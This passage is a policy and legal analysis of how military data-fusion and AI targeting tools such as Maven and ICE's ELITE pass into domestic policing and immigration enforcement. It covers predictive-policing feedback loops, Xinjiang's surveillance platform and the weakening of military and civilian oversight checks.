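A lead from a data-fusion platform is much harder to trace than one from a single aircraft or phone tracker, where a defence lawyer can ask for the tool's log. The platform may combine a benefits form, an old arrest, a number plate and an estimate of where someone lives. Any of these may be wrong, and the officer may see only a name on a list.

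### How records become a list of names

The software first merges records that appear to belong to the same person. Suppose 30,000 people in a country share a name. There are about 29,000 birth dates in 80 years, so each of them will on average share both name and birth date with one other person. An analyst tracking bomb-makers can accept a doubtful match, because a mistake usually just means more hours of surveillance. A police officer could arrest the wrong person, so a judge needs to know which details matched.

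The platform then links people through calls, addresses, cars and relatives. If everyone has 50 links, following them two steps out from one suspect can reach 2,500 people. An analyst may want all of them, because a courier's cousin can lead to the courier, but police need a reason that applies to the individual. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that a warrant to search a bar and its bartender did not let police search a customer who happened to be there.

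Military analysts have more video than they can watch, so they can use scores and alerts to choose what to look at first. Police can prioritize their reading in the same way, but an officer who stops someone must be able to state specific facts that justify suspicion, and an arrest requires probable cause. A score of 87 meets neither standard unless the officer can explain what produced it.

Finally, someone acts on the list. A soldier who trusts the identification may have grounds to attack an enemy fighter, but a police officer has to check that the record is current, that they have the right person and that the law allows a stop or an arrest.

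### Maven at Northern Command

All four steps can take place inside the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington research group CSIS, reports that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Detectors draw a yellow box around possible targets in live video. A user picks one, the software ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, and the user orders the strike from the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 matched an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff. CSIS maintains that the system's speed need not make judgements worse, but gives no error rate to support that.

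US Northern Command now uses Maven at the border but adopted it for a different purpose. Its commander, General Gregory Guillot, announced the move in August 2024, two weeks after Russian and Chinese bombers flew near Alaska. Aviation Week reported that he wanted to share data faster for homeland defence. By October 2025, the Army was describing the same software as support for border security.

That month Markowitz, the Army's data chief, described a link between Northern Command's Maven and Army Vantage, the Army's Palantir platform. Vantage's data on soldiers, training, equipment and supplies flow into Maven to show which units are ready for a mission. Markowitz told Breaking Defense that users who move between the systems keep "the same tools, the same identity, the same access to data". Maven also holds police records that the Army is not allowed to see, so the settings that control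 each user's access are an important legal barrier.

In May 2026 an Army data science team began working with the border task force's analysts. The task force had been relying on week-old data, according to *Advancing the frontline*, an Army account of the project (Mills, 2026). The Army team is building models in Maven to forecast where commanders should send mobile radars and quick reaction forces.

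| Question | What officials have documented | What remains inference or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Does Maven hold police data? | Yes, Northern Command's version includes police and Homeland Security records | Which databases, and how many residents they cover |
| Can the Army see those records? | Army readiness data flow into Maven | Whether any police records flow back |
| Does Maven forecast border crossings? | The Army is building models that forecast by area | Whether commanders have relied on them; they were not fully validated in June 2026 |
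| Does it rank people in the United States? | No public account describes this | The software ranks strike options abroad, but that doesn't show how Northern Command uses it |

Mills gives the models' target as an "accuracy rate of three to five standard deviations". A standard deviation measures spread, so this target doesn't show how often a forecast will be wrong. An inspector should ask how often the models beat a simple guess, such as last week's count for the same area.

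### ELITE and the raids in Oregon

Palantir built an app called ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement) for immigration enforcement. Nobody has documented that it shares code with Maven or with Palantir's earlier military software, so its known military connection is the company and the method. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* (2026) describes internal ICE material showing that the app puts potential deportation targets on a map and opens a dossier on each. According to IBTimes UK, the dossier has a photograph, birth date, immigration file number and last known address, with a score from 0 to 100 for how reliable the address is.

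The addresses come from the federal health department and other sources. ICE also planned to pay the data seller LexisNexis for records to feed into a Palantir platform, according to 404 Media's *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir*. *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's list of its AI systems, dates the app's first use to June 2025 and states that commercial language models extract addresses from warrants and criminal records.

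Fortune (2026) reports that Palantir's $30 million contract with ICE runs through 2027 and covers a platform called ImmigrationOS. *From Records to Raids*, a legal analysis by Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), says it is unclear whether ICE bought ELITE under that contract.

ELITE's score ranks addresses. It doesn't measure whether a person is dangerous or can lawfully be deported, and its formula is not public. Managers and officers add their own rankings. *Repression as a service* (Skinner, 2026), a critical blog post, quotes a passage from the app's user guide that mentions groups "specifically targeted by Leadership for action". 404 Media made the guide public in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. An ICE officer testified that his team would go to a denser area rather than to a house with one pin and a 10% chance that the person lived there.

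Choosing where to go by the density of pins can favour places with bad data. Forty pins in one apartment complex, each with a 10% chance of being right, would lead to an average of four people on the list, compared with 0.9 for a single house with a 90% score. A team under pressure to make arrests would choose the complex, even though most of its pins are wrong and hundreds of neighbours may live there.

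A raid in Woodburn, Oregon, on 30 October 2025 shows how such leads can turn into arrests. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes the evidence before Judge Mustafa Kasubhai. ELITE plotted people with an "immigration nexus", which could mean any earlier contact with the immigration authorities, including by people who had since become citizens. Testimony described its leads as generally "not accurate". Officers called an apartment complex "target rich" because several cars there had owners with a criminal or immigration nexus. They then followed a white van because its registered owner was on a target list, without confirming who was driving. One agent said his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day.

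Officers arrested more than 30 people in Woodburn. Immigration lawyers reached only five of them, and all five won release after courts found their detentions unlawful, according to OPB's *Five farmworkers released after Woodburn ICE detentions deemed unlawful* (2025). Those five may not be typical of the others arrested.

In February 2026 Kasubhai barred ICE from making civil immigration arrests in Oregon without a warrant unless the arresting agent first finds probable cause that the particular person is likely to escape before agents can get a warrant. The government must also report every 30 days on its warrantless arrests, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. The order leaves ICE free to use ELITE but limits what officers may do with its leads. ICE has appealed.

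### How ICE and Palantir describe the software

DHS says that ELITE's outputs are "limited to normalized address data", that officers check them, and that they are not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. It therefore doesn't class the app as "high-impact", a label that would bring risk-management duties. FedScoop reports that ELITE is one of 46 uses that the department first presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. According to The Daily Beast, the officer in Oregon said the app could show 100% and still be wrong, and added, "You still do your checks".

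The department's description may be accurate for the language model, which extracts addresses. But officers use the whole app, including the map and the score, to decide where to go, and in Woodburn the checks that followed were poor. An inspector should classify a system by every step from the first record to the arrest. Otherwise, an agency can avoid scrutiny by describing only the part that uses AI.

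Palantir presents itself as a "data processor" whose customers decide how to use their data, according to Nextgov's *How Trump's DC takeover could supercharge surveillance*. The customers do make the arrests, but the company is still responsible for its design choices, such as whether a map shows density or how prominently a dossier shows the age of an address.

Both organisations had trouble accounting for one set of health records. A federal judge, Vince Chhabria, had allowed Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to give ICE certain details about immigrants without lawful status. In January 2026, health officials sent ICE data on millions of people, including some in the country legally. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* reports that ICE passed the data to Palantir. Chhabria paused the sharing in late May, but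 health officials later sent the same file again by mistake. ICE deleted it, searched more widely and found that half a dozen users still had copies of the January version.

An ICE official told the court it was technically difficult to promise that the agency had found every variation of the file. Palantir said it had purged the data as instructed. When the states suing the government asked how officials had made sure of this, the answer was that ICE had shared the data in a Microsoft Teams chat, from which it had been deleted. The filings don't establish whether anyone used the January file in ELITE.

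Access has also been loosely controlled. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) cites five ICE officials who said that every deportation officer's phone comes with ELITE. One of them said that new officers can use it before their background checks are complete. ICE had not published the privacy assessment that the law requires.

### Predictive policing and the feedback loop

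American police tried ranking places and people years before ELITE. Predictive policing uses past records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. The best-known product, PredPol, came from researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, whose funders included the Army Research Office. In *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime* (2011), George Mohler, Martin Short and colleagues adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks to burglary:

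λ(x, t) = μ(x) + Σ g(x − xᵢ, t − tᵢ)

Here λ is the expected rate of crime at place x and time t, and μ is the place's usual rate. Because burglars often return to the same street, each earlier crime i, at place xᵢ and time tᵢ, adds an amount g that shrinks with distance and time. The Army paid for some of the mathematics, and members of the group also applied this kind of model to civilian deaths in Iraq. But the burglary study used Los Angeles police records, so calling PredPol a battlefield algorithm goes too far.

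The model needs data on where crimes happen, but police have data only on the crimes that someone records. Suppose two neighbourhoods, A and B, have the same amount of crime, but by chance police have 11 records from A and 10 from B. Each day they send their one spare patrol to the neighbourhood with more records, and the patrol finds two crimes that nobody would have reported.

| | Records in A | Records in B |
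|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 | 10 |
| After 30 days, if only the patrol records crime | 71 | 10 |
| After 30 days, if residents also report three crimes a day in each | 161 | 100 |

A now looks far more dangerous, although nothing about it has changed. Reports from residents reduce the error, but the patrol still never visits B. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), by Danielle Ensign, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues, showed that the problem can persist when police divide patrols in proportion to past discoveries. If police learn only from what patrols find, a neighbourhood with slightly more crime eventually gets nearly all the patrols. The paper's remedy is to give less weight to discoveries in places that police visit often.

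Military and immigration systems could develop the same loop. The Army trains its border models on detection counts, and radars detect people only where the Army has put them. If an "immigration nexus" includes any earlier contact with officers, a raid can create records that make the same area look denser next time. No one has measured either effect. Analysts could test for both by sending some patrols or radars to randomly chosen places and comparing the results.

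### How accurate predictive policing was

PredPol's best results come from trials in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, which Mohler and colleagues published in 2015. The model predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts did, and patrols that followed it were associated with a 7.4% fall in crime. Several of the researchers had a stake in the company, but police switched between the two methods at random, which makes this stronger evidence than a marketing claim. A related trial found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when police used the model and days when they used analysts' maps, but that comparison would not reveal any bias already in the analysts' maps.

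Results in ordinary use could be far worse. The Markup, a news organisation, examined 23,631 predictions made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018, and found that fewer than 0.5% matched a reported crime of the predicted type. Most small areas have no crime on a given shift, so a low rate doesn't prove that an analyst would have done better. Plainfield's police said they had hardly used the predictions, so prevention is unlikely to explain the low rate, and the city would have got little for its money even if the predictions had been accurate.

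Lists that ranked people also performed poorly in Los Angeles and Chicago. The LASER programme in Los Angeles used Palantir software and gave people points for gang membership, violent arrests and being on parole or probation. It added a point for each recorded contact with police, so a stop could raise a person's score and lead to another stop. In 2019 the police department's inspector general found that 44% of the "chronic offenders" on its list had at most one arrest for a violent crime. In Chicago, RAND researchers found that people on an early version of the city's "heat list" were no more likely than similar people to become victims of shootings, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

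Cities gave different reasons for ending their use of predictive policing. Los Angeles ended LASER in 2019 after the inspector general criticized it. The city dropped PredPol in 2020, when the police chief cited the financial strain of the pandemic. The inspector general had been unable to tell whether PredPol reduced crime. Santa Cruz, California, an early PredPol customer, banned predictive policing that same year over concerns about racial bias. Weak evidence of a benefit made the software easy to cut, but money and public pressure also mattered, so these decisions don't prove that every such forecast fails.

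### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

Police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang have used a data-fusion system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, to help select huge numbers of people for detention. The platform came from China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned defence contractor, and its name echoes a Chinese military term for different services fighting as one force. This suggests that the method was borrowed from the military, but doesn't show that the platform shares code with a weapon system.

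Human Rights Watch obtained the police app connected to the platform and reverse-engineered it with a security firm's help. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes how the app collected personal details, reported suspicious behaviour and sent officials to investigate people the system flagged. The app listed 36 types of people for special attention, including those who avoided their neighbours or often used the back door. It also treated many ordinary internet tools, such as WhatsApp, as suspicious.

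Many of the rules were simple. If a household used an unusual amount of electricity, the app could send an official to ask why and choose an explanation from a menu, such as new appliances. The app also scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, which gave them a reason to find something suspicious. Even software without advanced AI can do great harm if the authorities treat ordinary life as suspicious and detain people without trial.

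Documents leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists later in 2019 showed that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to what the government called education and training, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture and concluded that the platform had flagged the vast majority for lawful behaviour. One woman was on the list because of phone calls from a foreign number, which turned out to be her sister's.

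The Chinese government described its campaign as a response to terrorism, and Xinjiang had suffered deadly attacks. But the leaked records show no meaningful chance for flagged people to contest the reason before they were detained. The Woodburn workers had no such chance either. ELITE and the Chinese platform are not equivalent, because the workers who found lawyers could challenge their detention in court afterwards and win release. That remedy helps only people who can reach a court and find out why officers came.

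### Four checks before anyone acts on a list

Every record should carry its source, its date, the legal authority for collecting it and the purposes for which police may use it. An inspector can then pick 50 names at random and trace each detail back to the original document. Summaries should also link to their sources. ICE uses a language model to summarise tips from the public, according to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, and an officer reading a summary should be able to open the original tip. An agency also has to know where every copy of a record is, or it cannot obey an order to delete that record.

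Every score needs a reason that an officer can read out and a judge can question. For an address score, the reason might be a utility bill from last month or a benefits form from 2019. The agency should also test whether the scores match how often the addresses are correct. Roughly 85% of addresses scored between 80 and 90 should be correct, and ICE could calculate this from its own visits. Few agencies publish such tests. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that an earlier inventory included model performance results for only 16% of DHS's contractor-built AI uses.

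People also need a way to correct a record. Federal law on matching data between agencies generally requires an agency to give a person notice and a chance to verify the information before acting against them. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues find no sign that ICE gave people on ELITE's map either, though it is unclear whether the law covers the app. Nextgov reports that new White House rules dropped a separate duty to tell people when AI might affect them. Police can reasonably object that advance notice would help a suspect escape. When that is a risk, someone outside the team could check the record before an arrest, and the agency could tell the person afterwards. Any correction must reach every agency that received the record, or an error such as an old address will return with the next update.

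The last check is a log that links each search to whom officers then stopped, what they found and whether they let the person go. The reports ordered in Oregon cover arrests without warrants, but they would miss a driver whom officers stopped because of a wrong number-plate match and released ten minutes later. Without records of those stops, nobody can calculate how often the list was wrong. The log should also mark which records came from residents and which from police activity, so analysts can keep the software from treating past patrols it prompted as evidence of crime.

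## Deciding who can inspect the system and stop it

A search log protects people only if someone outside the team can read it and halt the searches. The armed forces and the police answer to different outsiders. When a system moves to the police, most of the military checks end, and many of the civilian ones start only if somebody sues, complains or asks for money.

### Checks on a system in military hands

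The Pentagon's main rule on AI weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops use it. Any of them can refuse. Before the second approval, they must confirm that testing was realistic, operators have adequate training and lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

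Many weapons are exempt from the senior review. It doesn't apply when an operator picks each target, when a supervised system defends a base against incoming drones or missiles, or when a weapon uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, as a jammer does. The deputy secretary can also waive it for urgent military need. Ayoub reports that no weapon had been required to go through the review as of 2019, and that in 2023 the Pentagon declined to say whether this was still true.

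The directive does not cover most systems that police want, because it excludes unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. A military can use a surveillance drone or face-matching software in a war for years without the review it requires.

The directive has one rule that a police buyer should copy, which requires a new review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets change substantially. A move from a battlefield to a city changes at least two of those, but the rule binds only the Defense Department. The directive has a clause on international sales and transfers but none on transfers to American police.

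| Military check | What it can refuse | After a transfer to police |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review of weapons | The purchase or modification of an unlawful weapon | Ends, and never applied to most software |
| Senior review under 3000.09 | Development or use of an autonomous weapon | Ends, and never applied to unarmed systems |
| Operational testing office | A major programme's test plan; full production must wait for its report | Ends, though a buyer can ask for old reports |
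| Intelligence-oversight rules | Collection or storage of information about Americans without an authorised purpose | End if police run the system, but continue if soldiers do |
| Congressional committees | Money and new legal powers | Continue only for federal agencies and federal grants |

### Checks on police and immigration agencies

| Civilian check | What it can refuse or stop | Why it may never start |
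|---|---|---|
| Judges | A warrant, a piece of evidence or, in a lawsuit, a whole practice | Nobody applies for a warrant or knows enough to sue |
| Inspectors general | Nothing directly, but they can open files and publish findings | They choose other subjects, or the head of the department blocks an inquiry |
| Civil-rights offices | Usually nothing directly, but they can investigate complaints and advise against a use | People don't know that a system flagged them |
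| City councils | Money, and the purchase itself where local law requires a vote | A loan, grant or free trial keeps the system out of the budget |
| Prosecutors | Charges that depend on the tool | Police don't mention the tool, or the case is a civil deportation |

Judges have the most power on this list, as the Baltimore ruling on aerial cameras showed, but they can act only when someone brings a case. Inspectors general can open inquiries themselves, but federal law lets the Secretary of Homeland Security block an inspector general's inquiry to protect certain sensitive information, such as intelligence. The secretary's reasons must go to Congress. The Defense Secretary has a similar power.

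Immigration cases largely lack another check, the exclusion of unlawfully obtained evidence. In *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government can generally use evidence from an unlawful arrest in a deportation hearing, with a possible exception for egregious violations. There is also no criminal prosecutor who has to decide whether the evidence supports a charge. Someone detained because a face matcher returned the wrong name may need a lawyer and a federal judge to get released.

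### The EU exemption depends on how people use the system

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the makers and users of AI systems, but Article 2 exempts systems insofar as they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".

"In so far" ties the exemption to a particular use, so the same program can be exempt at an army base and subject to the law at a police station. "Exclusively" means a company selling one product to both the army and the police must comply with the law, although the army's own use stays exempt. The type of organisation makes no difference, so the exemption covers a private contractor working for the army but not a soldier who runs the software to help police investigate a crime.

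Under Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, a military system comes within the law if someone uses it for law enforcement, even temporarily, and whoever does so should make sure it complies. A police force that borrows an army's drone detector for a football tournament may therefore need documents on training and testing that the army refuses to release. Recitals guide interpretation and are not binding, but the word "exclusively" in the Act's binding military exemption leads to the same result.

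A system transferred to policing is again covered by a law that, for now, is only partly in force. Some bans have applied since February 2025, including one on using only a profile to predict that a person will commit a crime. The duties for high-risk police systems had not begun to apply by early December 2026.

Governments may also stretch "national security" to cover ordinary policing or border control. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* notes that the EU's highest court reads security exceptions strictly, so a ministry could not rely on the label alone. EU data-protection law applies alongside the AI Act, as another Verfassungsblog article explains, but it has its own national-security exclusion.

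### The American exemption depends on the system

The main federal rule for civilian agencies is M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It treats AI as high-impact when the output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. An agency that can't do this must stop using the system, unless its own chief AI officer grants a waiver.

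The memorandum does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. By law, these are systems that agencies use for intelligence or to command military forces, that are part of a weapon, or that are critical to a military or intelligence mission. Systems that must stay classified also count, but routine business software such as payroll does not.

Three systems show how much this matters:

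- Maven at US Northern Command is almost certainly exempt, even when its users look at police records, because commanders use it to direct forces. Under the EU's test, using it for policing would bring it within the law.
- ICE's app ELITE belongs to a civilian agency, so the memorandum can apply, but the department's decision not to class it as high-impact removed the extra duties.
- A face matcher that a city police force buys is outside the memorandum altogether, because the rule binds only federal agencies.

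National security systems had their own safeguards until June 2026. A 2024 memorandum from President Biden banned some uses of AI and required testing and risk assessments for others. Ayoub considered it weak because agencies could renew waivers every year without limit and no outside body checked whether they complied.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded it on 5 June. The new memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", which adds little to existing law, and it creates no right enforceable in court. It also ordered officials to write a policy on AI in national security systems by early September that matches the civilian rules where appropriate.

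The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the Biden memorandum outdated and argues that it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the privacy group EPIC, objects that the replacement gives agencies little information on how to protect civil liberties. That is a fair criticism of the new memorandum's text, though a detailed policy could answer it if the public can read that policy.

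### When soldiers run the system for a civilian agency

If soldiers keep operating a system after its transfer, the Posse Comitatus Act applies to their use of it. Courts ask whether troops took a direct and active part in law enforcement, whether military help pervaded the civilian agency's work, and whether troops subjected residents to military compulsion. These tests come largely from cases about the 1973 standoff at Wounded Knee, South Dakota. In one of them, *United States v. Red Feather* (1975), a federal judge treated aerial photography, advice and supplying equipment as passive help, which the act allows, and arrests and searches as active help, which it forbids.

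Federal law also lets troops operate equipment to track ground traffic up to 25 miles inside the border, if they first detected that traffic outside the country. A radar operator who follows a truck across the border and alerts Border Patrol is therefore probably acting lawfully. It is unclear from the Wounded Knee cases whether a soldier may look up the driver's address in a data-fusion platform and send it to ICE, so a military lawyer should approve such searches beforehand.

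Separate Pentagon rules cover information about Americans, and they differ by type of unit. Military intelligence units work under Executive Order 12333 and a Pentagon manual. They need an authorised intelligence purpose, and they generally have up to five years to decide whether they may keep information they collected about Americans in the United States. Other military units come under an older directive, which forbids them to collect information on people unconnected with the Defense Department unless a military mission requires it. They must generally destroy such information within 90 days unless they have authority to keep it. An inspector should therefore ask which kind of unit runs the software, because the answer could change the time limit.

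The military has abused such powers before. During the Vietnam War, an Army programme used about 1,500 agents to watch civil-rights groups and anti-war protesters and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*.

The biggest gap today is in purchased data. The government maintains that it needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over location records, but not to buy similar records from a data broker. A 2024 framework provides for extra protection for sensitive purchases but lets each agency decide what counts as a "substantial" volume of Americans' information. Just Security warns that language models make this data more revealing, because an analyst could ask a model which people are likely to attend a protest. The intelligence rules may still forbid that question, but someone has to review analysts' queries to find out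 whether they asked it.

### Court rulings on troops in American cities

In 2025 President Trump sent more than 8,000 National Guard troops and Marines to six American cities. He ordered 4,000 Guard members to Los Angeles (FOX 11 Los Angeles, *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules*, 2026), and that deployment led to the longest-running court case.

The most important ruling so far is the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Illinois* (December 2025), about Chicago. A federal statute lets a president take control of a state's National Guard if he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". The court said "regular forces" probably means the full-time military. If so, a president can rely on the clause only where the military could lawfully enforce the law, and the Posse Comitatus Act makes such situations rare. This reading is provisional because the court was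 deciding an emergency request, but the deployment in Los Angeles still ended after the ruling.

On 23 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the federal takeover of California's National Guard had probably been illegal. Somin (2026) notes in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles* that the decision has little immediate effect because the troops had already left. It matters for future cases because it confirms that judges can review such a deployment and owe the president only limited deference. The court also rejected the president's claim of a "rebellion" in Los Angeles, according to a statement from California's governor in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026).

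In a separate decision in September 2025, a judge ruled that troops in Los Angeles had broken the Posse Comitatus Act, but an appeals court suspended the order within days. In Washington, D.C., where the president commands the Guard, a trial judge ruled against the deployment in November 2025. The next month, an appeals court let the deployment continue while it considered the case.

These cases are about troops on the streets, so even a final ruling that ordered them all home would not decide whether a military analyst in another state may keep searching records for the police.

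### Fewer testers and fewer complaint investigators

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink from 94 people to 46, and ended its contractor support. Ayoub puts the office's workload at 268 weapons systems, or nearly six per employee. With the same workload, the old staff would have had about three each. The Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

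Hegseth's order gave efficiency as the reason. It said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Some duplication is likely, because the Army, Navy and Air Force run their own tests. But independent testers are useful because they don't run the programme. The Army had put about $1.5 billion into an augmented-reality headset by 2023, when a congressman revealed that most soldiers who wore it had reported at least one physical impairment. With fewer testers, police buyers will probably have fewer independent reports to ask for.

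The Department of Homeland Security made a more drastic change in March 2025, when it moved to close its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which had about 150 staff. ProPublica reported that the closure froze about 600 cases. The department said such offices had obstructed immigration enforcement by adding bureaucratic hurdles. After advocacy groups sued, it said it would still carry out the functions required by law.

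The face-matching app Mobile Fortify and ELITE both came into use that spring or early summer. The civil-rights office would have been an obvious choice to review them. It could mainly investigate and advise, so it might not have stopped either one, but it could have asked for error rates before officers started relying on the apps.

President Trump had also dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. In September, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate the inspectors. Homeland Security's inspector general kept his post.

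### What Congress is considering

The annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027 could turn parts of directive 3000.09 into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer rewrite them alone. As Liang describes it, the version from the Senate Armed Services Committee would:

- keep the senior review of autonomous weapons;
- require a way for operators to intervene or shut a system down;
- make the military keep records of how a system selected its targets;
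- create a store of reports on failures and near misses.

The last of these could help police buyers a great deal, but only if Congress let them read the reports. The committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than several rival bills from Democratic senators. The House version leaves more decisions to the Pentagon. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House had passed its bill by mid-October 2026, while the Senate's version was still the committee's text.

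Congress already has some information. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records an enacted provision on notifying Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09. NSPM-11 ordered a revision of the directive, and in June 2026 Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth about it and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing. One senator's letter can't compel an answer, but a committee can subpoena documents or withhold money.

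In 2024, the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped federal agencies, including the Pentagon, from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Senate never took it up. A similar bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, is pending.

### One counter-drone system in three sets of hands

Suppose that a company sells a system with cameras, software that spots drones and a jammer that disables them. The system is invented, but the rules are real:

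1. The Pentagon buys it for a base overseas. An operator chooses which drones to jam, so the senior review under 3000.09 does not apply. Even if the software chose, the exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects would cover the jammer. Military lawyers can still reject the system, Congress can refuse the money, and the base commander can switch it off.
2. The Pentagon lends it to US Customs and Border Protection. The Defense Secretary can refuse the loan, and the head of the border agency can decline it. If the department classes the software as high-impact, its chief AI officer can insist on testing or stop its use. The aviation regulator can object, although with the laser in Texas it could only close the airspace. Once border officers operate the system, the military can take it back but no longer supervises each use.
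3. A city's police force buys the same model with a federal grant. The state agency, FEMA or the Secretary of Homeland Security can turn down the application. Federal officials can refuse to certify the officers or to allow the jammer. The council can refuse the purchase if it hears about it in time. Later, a judge can exclude the system's recordings from a trial, and a prosecutor can decline to use them.

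The Pentagon is trying to speed up counter-drone purchases. Hegseth issued a memo on them in October 2026, and *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he reissued it in November. Vincent's earlier report, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (2026), quotes a spokesperson for the military's counter-drone task force as saying that it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". That urgency makes sense for a base under drone attack, but a city that wants the system for next summer's concerts has time to test it.

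More people can block the system at the police stage than at any other, but none of them has to find out how often the software mistakes a harmless object for a hostile drone in that city. Grant reviewers don't score this error rate, and a judge will see only the cases that reach court. The city can assign the task of measuring it to an official outside the police force, who should be able to read the logs, suspend the system the same day and decide when it may restart.

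## Bans, recalls and approval votes by governments

A city official can suspend a system only while the rule granting that power remains in force, and such rules can be short-lived. Between 2015 and 2025, US presidents banned some military equipment for police, lifted the ban, imposed a longer one and lifted that too. Rules that needed a vote in Congress, a state legislature or a city council have mostly lasted longer. Nearly all of this evidence concerns vehicles, weapons and robots, but it is the best there is on what happens when a government tries to stop a transfer or reverse one.

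### Ten years of reversals

In August 2014 an officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, an unarmed 18-year-old, and police met the protests that followed with armoured vehicles and military-style rifles. Until then the Pentagon had released only county totals for the 1033 surplus program. It published full details that November, according to The Marshall Project's *The Pentagon Finally Details Its Weapons for Cops Giveaway* (2014).

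President Obama responded with *Executive Order 13688* (January 2015), which covered federal grants as well as surplus military equipment. A working group then drew up two lists. Police could no longer get tracked armoured vehicles, armed aircraft or vehicles, guns of .50 calibre or more, grenade launchers, bayonets or camouflage uniforms. They could still get "controlled" items, such as wheeled armoured vehicles, if they met extra conditions. The Department of Justice said that armoured vehicles protect officers and civilians, but that tracked ones were designed for military operations and their appearance might undermine trust. Whether a vehicle was banned therefore depended partly on how it looked, although wheeled vehicles can do much the same job as tracked ones.

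President Trump revoked the order on 28 August 2017. The White House's *Presidential Executive Order on Restoring State, Tribal, and Local Law Enforcement's Access* (2017) said that the working group's recommendations "do not reflect the policy of the executive branch". Tracked vehicles and bayonets became available again, according to the Defense Logistics Agency's *President Obama's Executive Order 13688*, but grenade launchers did not, because the agency had stopped supplying them in 1999.

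Congress had put two of Obama's conditions for controlled items, local approval and written rules, into the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2016. Those two survived because a president cannot cancel them without Congress.

Blanks (2018), citing *USA Today*, noted that after the ban was lifted, police had taken far less military equipment by late April 2018 than by the same point in 2017. Possible reasons included weaker demand and a shortage of some items. Either way, the ban had probably not prevented many requests.

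President Biden's staff prepared a new order in his first days in office but dropped it after police groups lobbied against it, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Biden's clamp-down on military gear to local police has giant loophole* (2022). Biden signed *Executive Order 14074* in May 2022. It applied to surplus military equipment and to purchases made with federal money or from federal agencies or contractors. The list of restricted equipment now included silencers, most explosives, armed drones and any weapon system covered by Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons.

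The order had two important exceptions. Accredited bomb squads could still get explosives, which Dallas police had attached to a bomb-disposal robot in 2016. Police could also get armoured vehicles if they certified that they would use them only for disasters, active shooters, hostage rescues, searches or counter-terrorism. Responsible Statecraft had criticised an earlier draft that exempted only disaster work, arguing that the Pentagon could not check how police used a vehicle afterwards. The final order widened that exemption to cover most of the reasons a police force would give for wanting an armoured vehicle.

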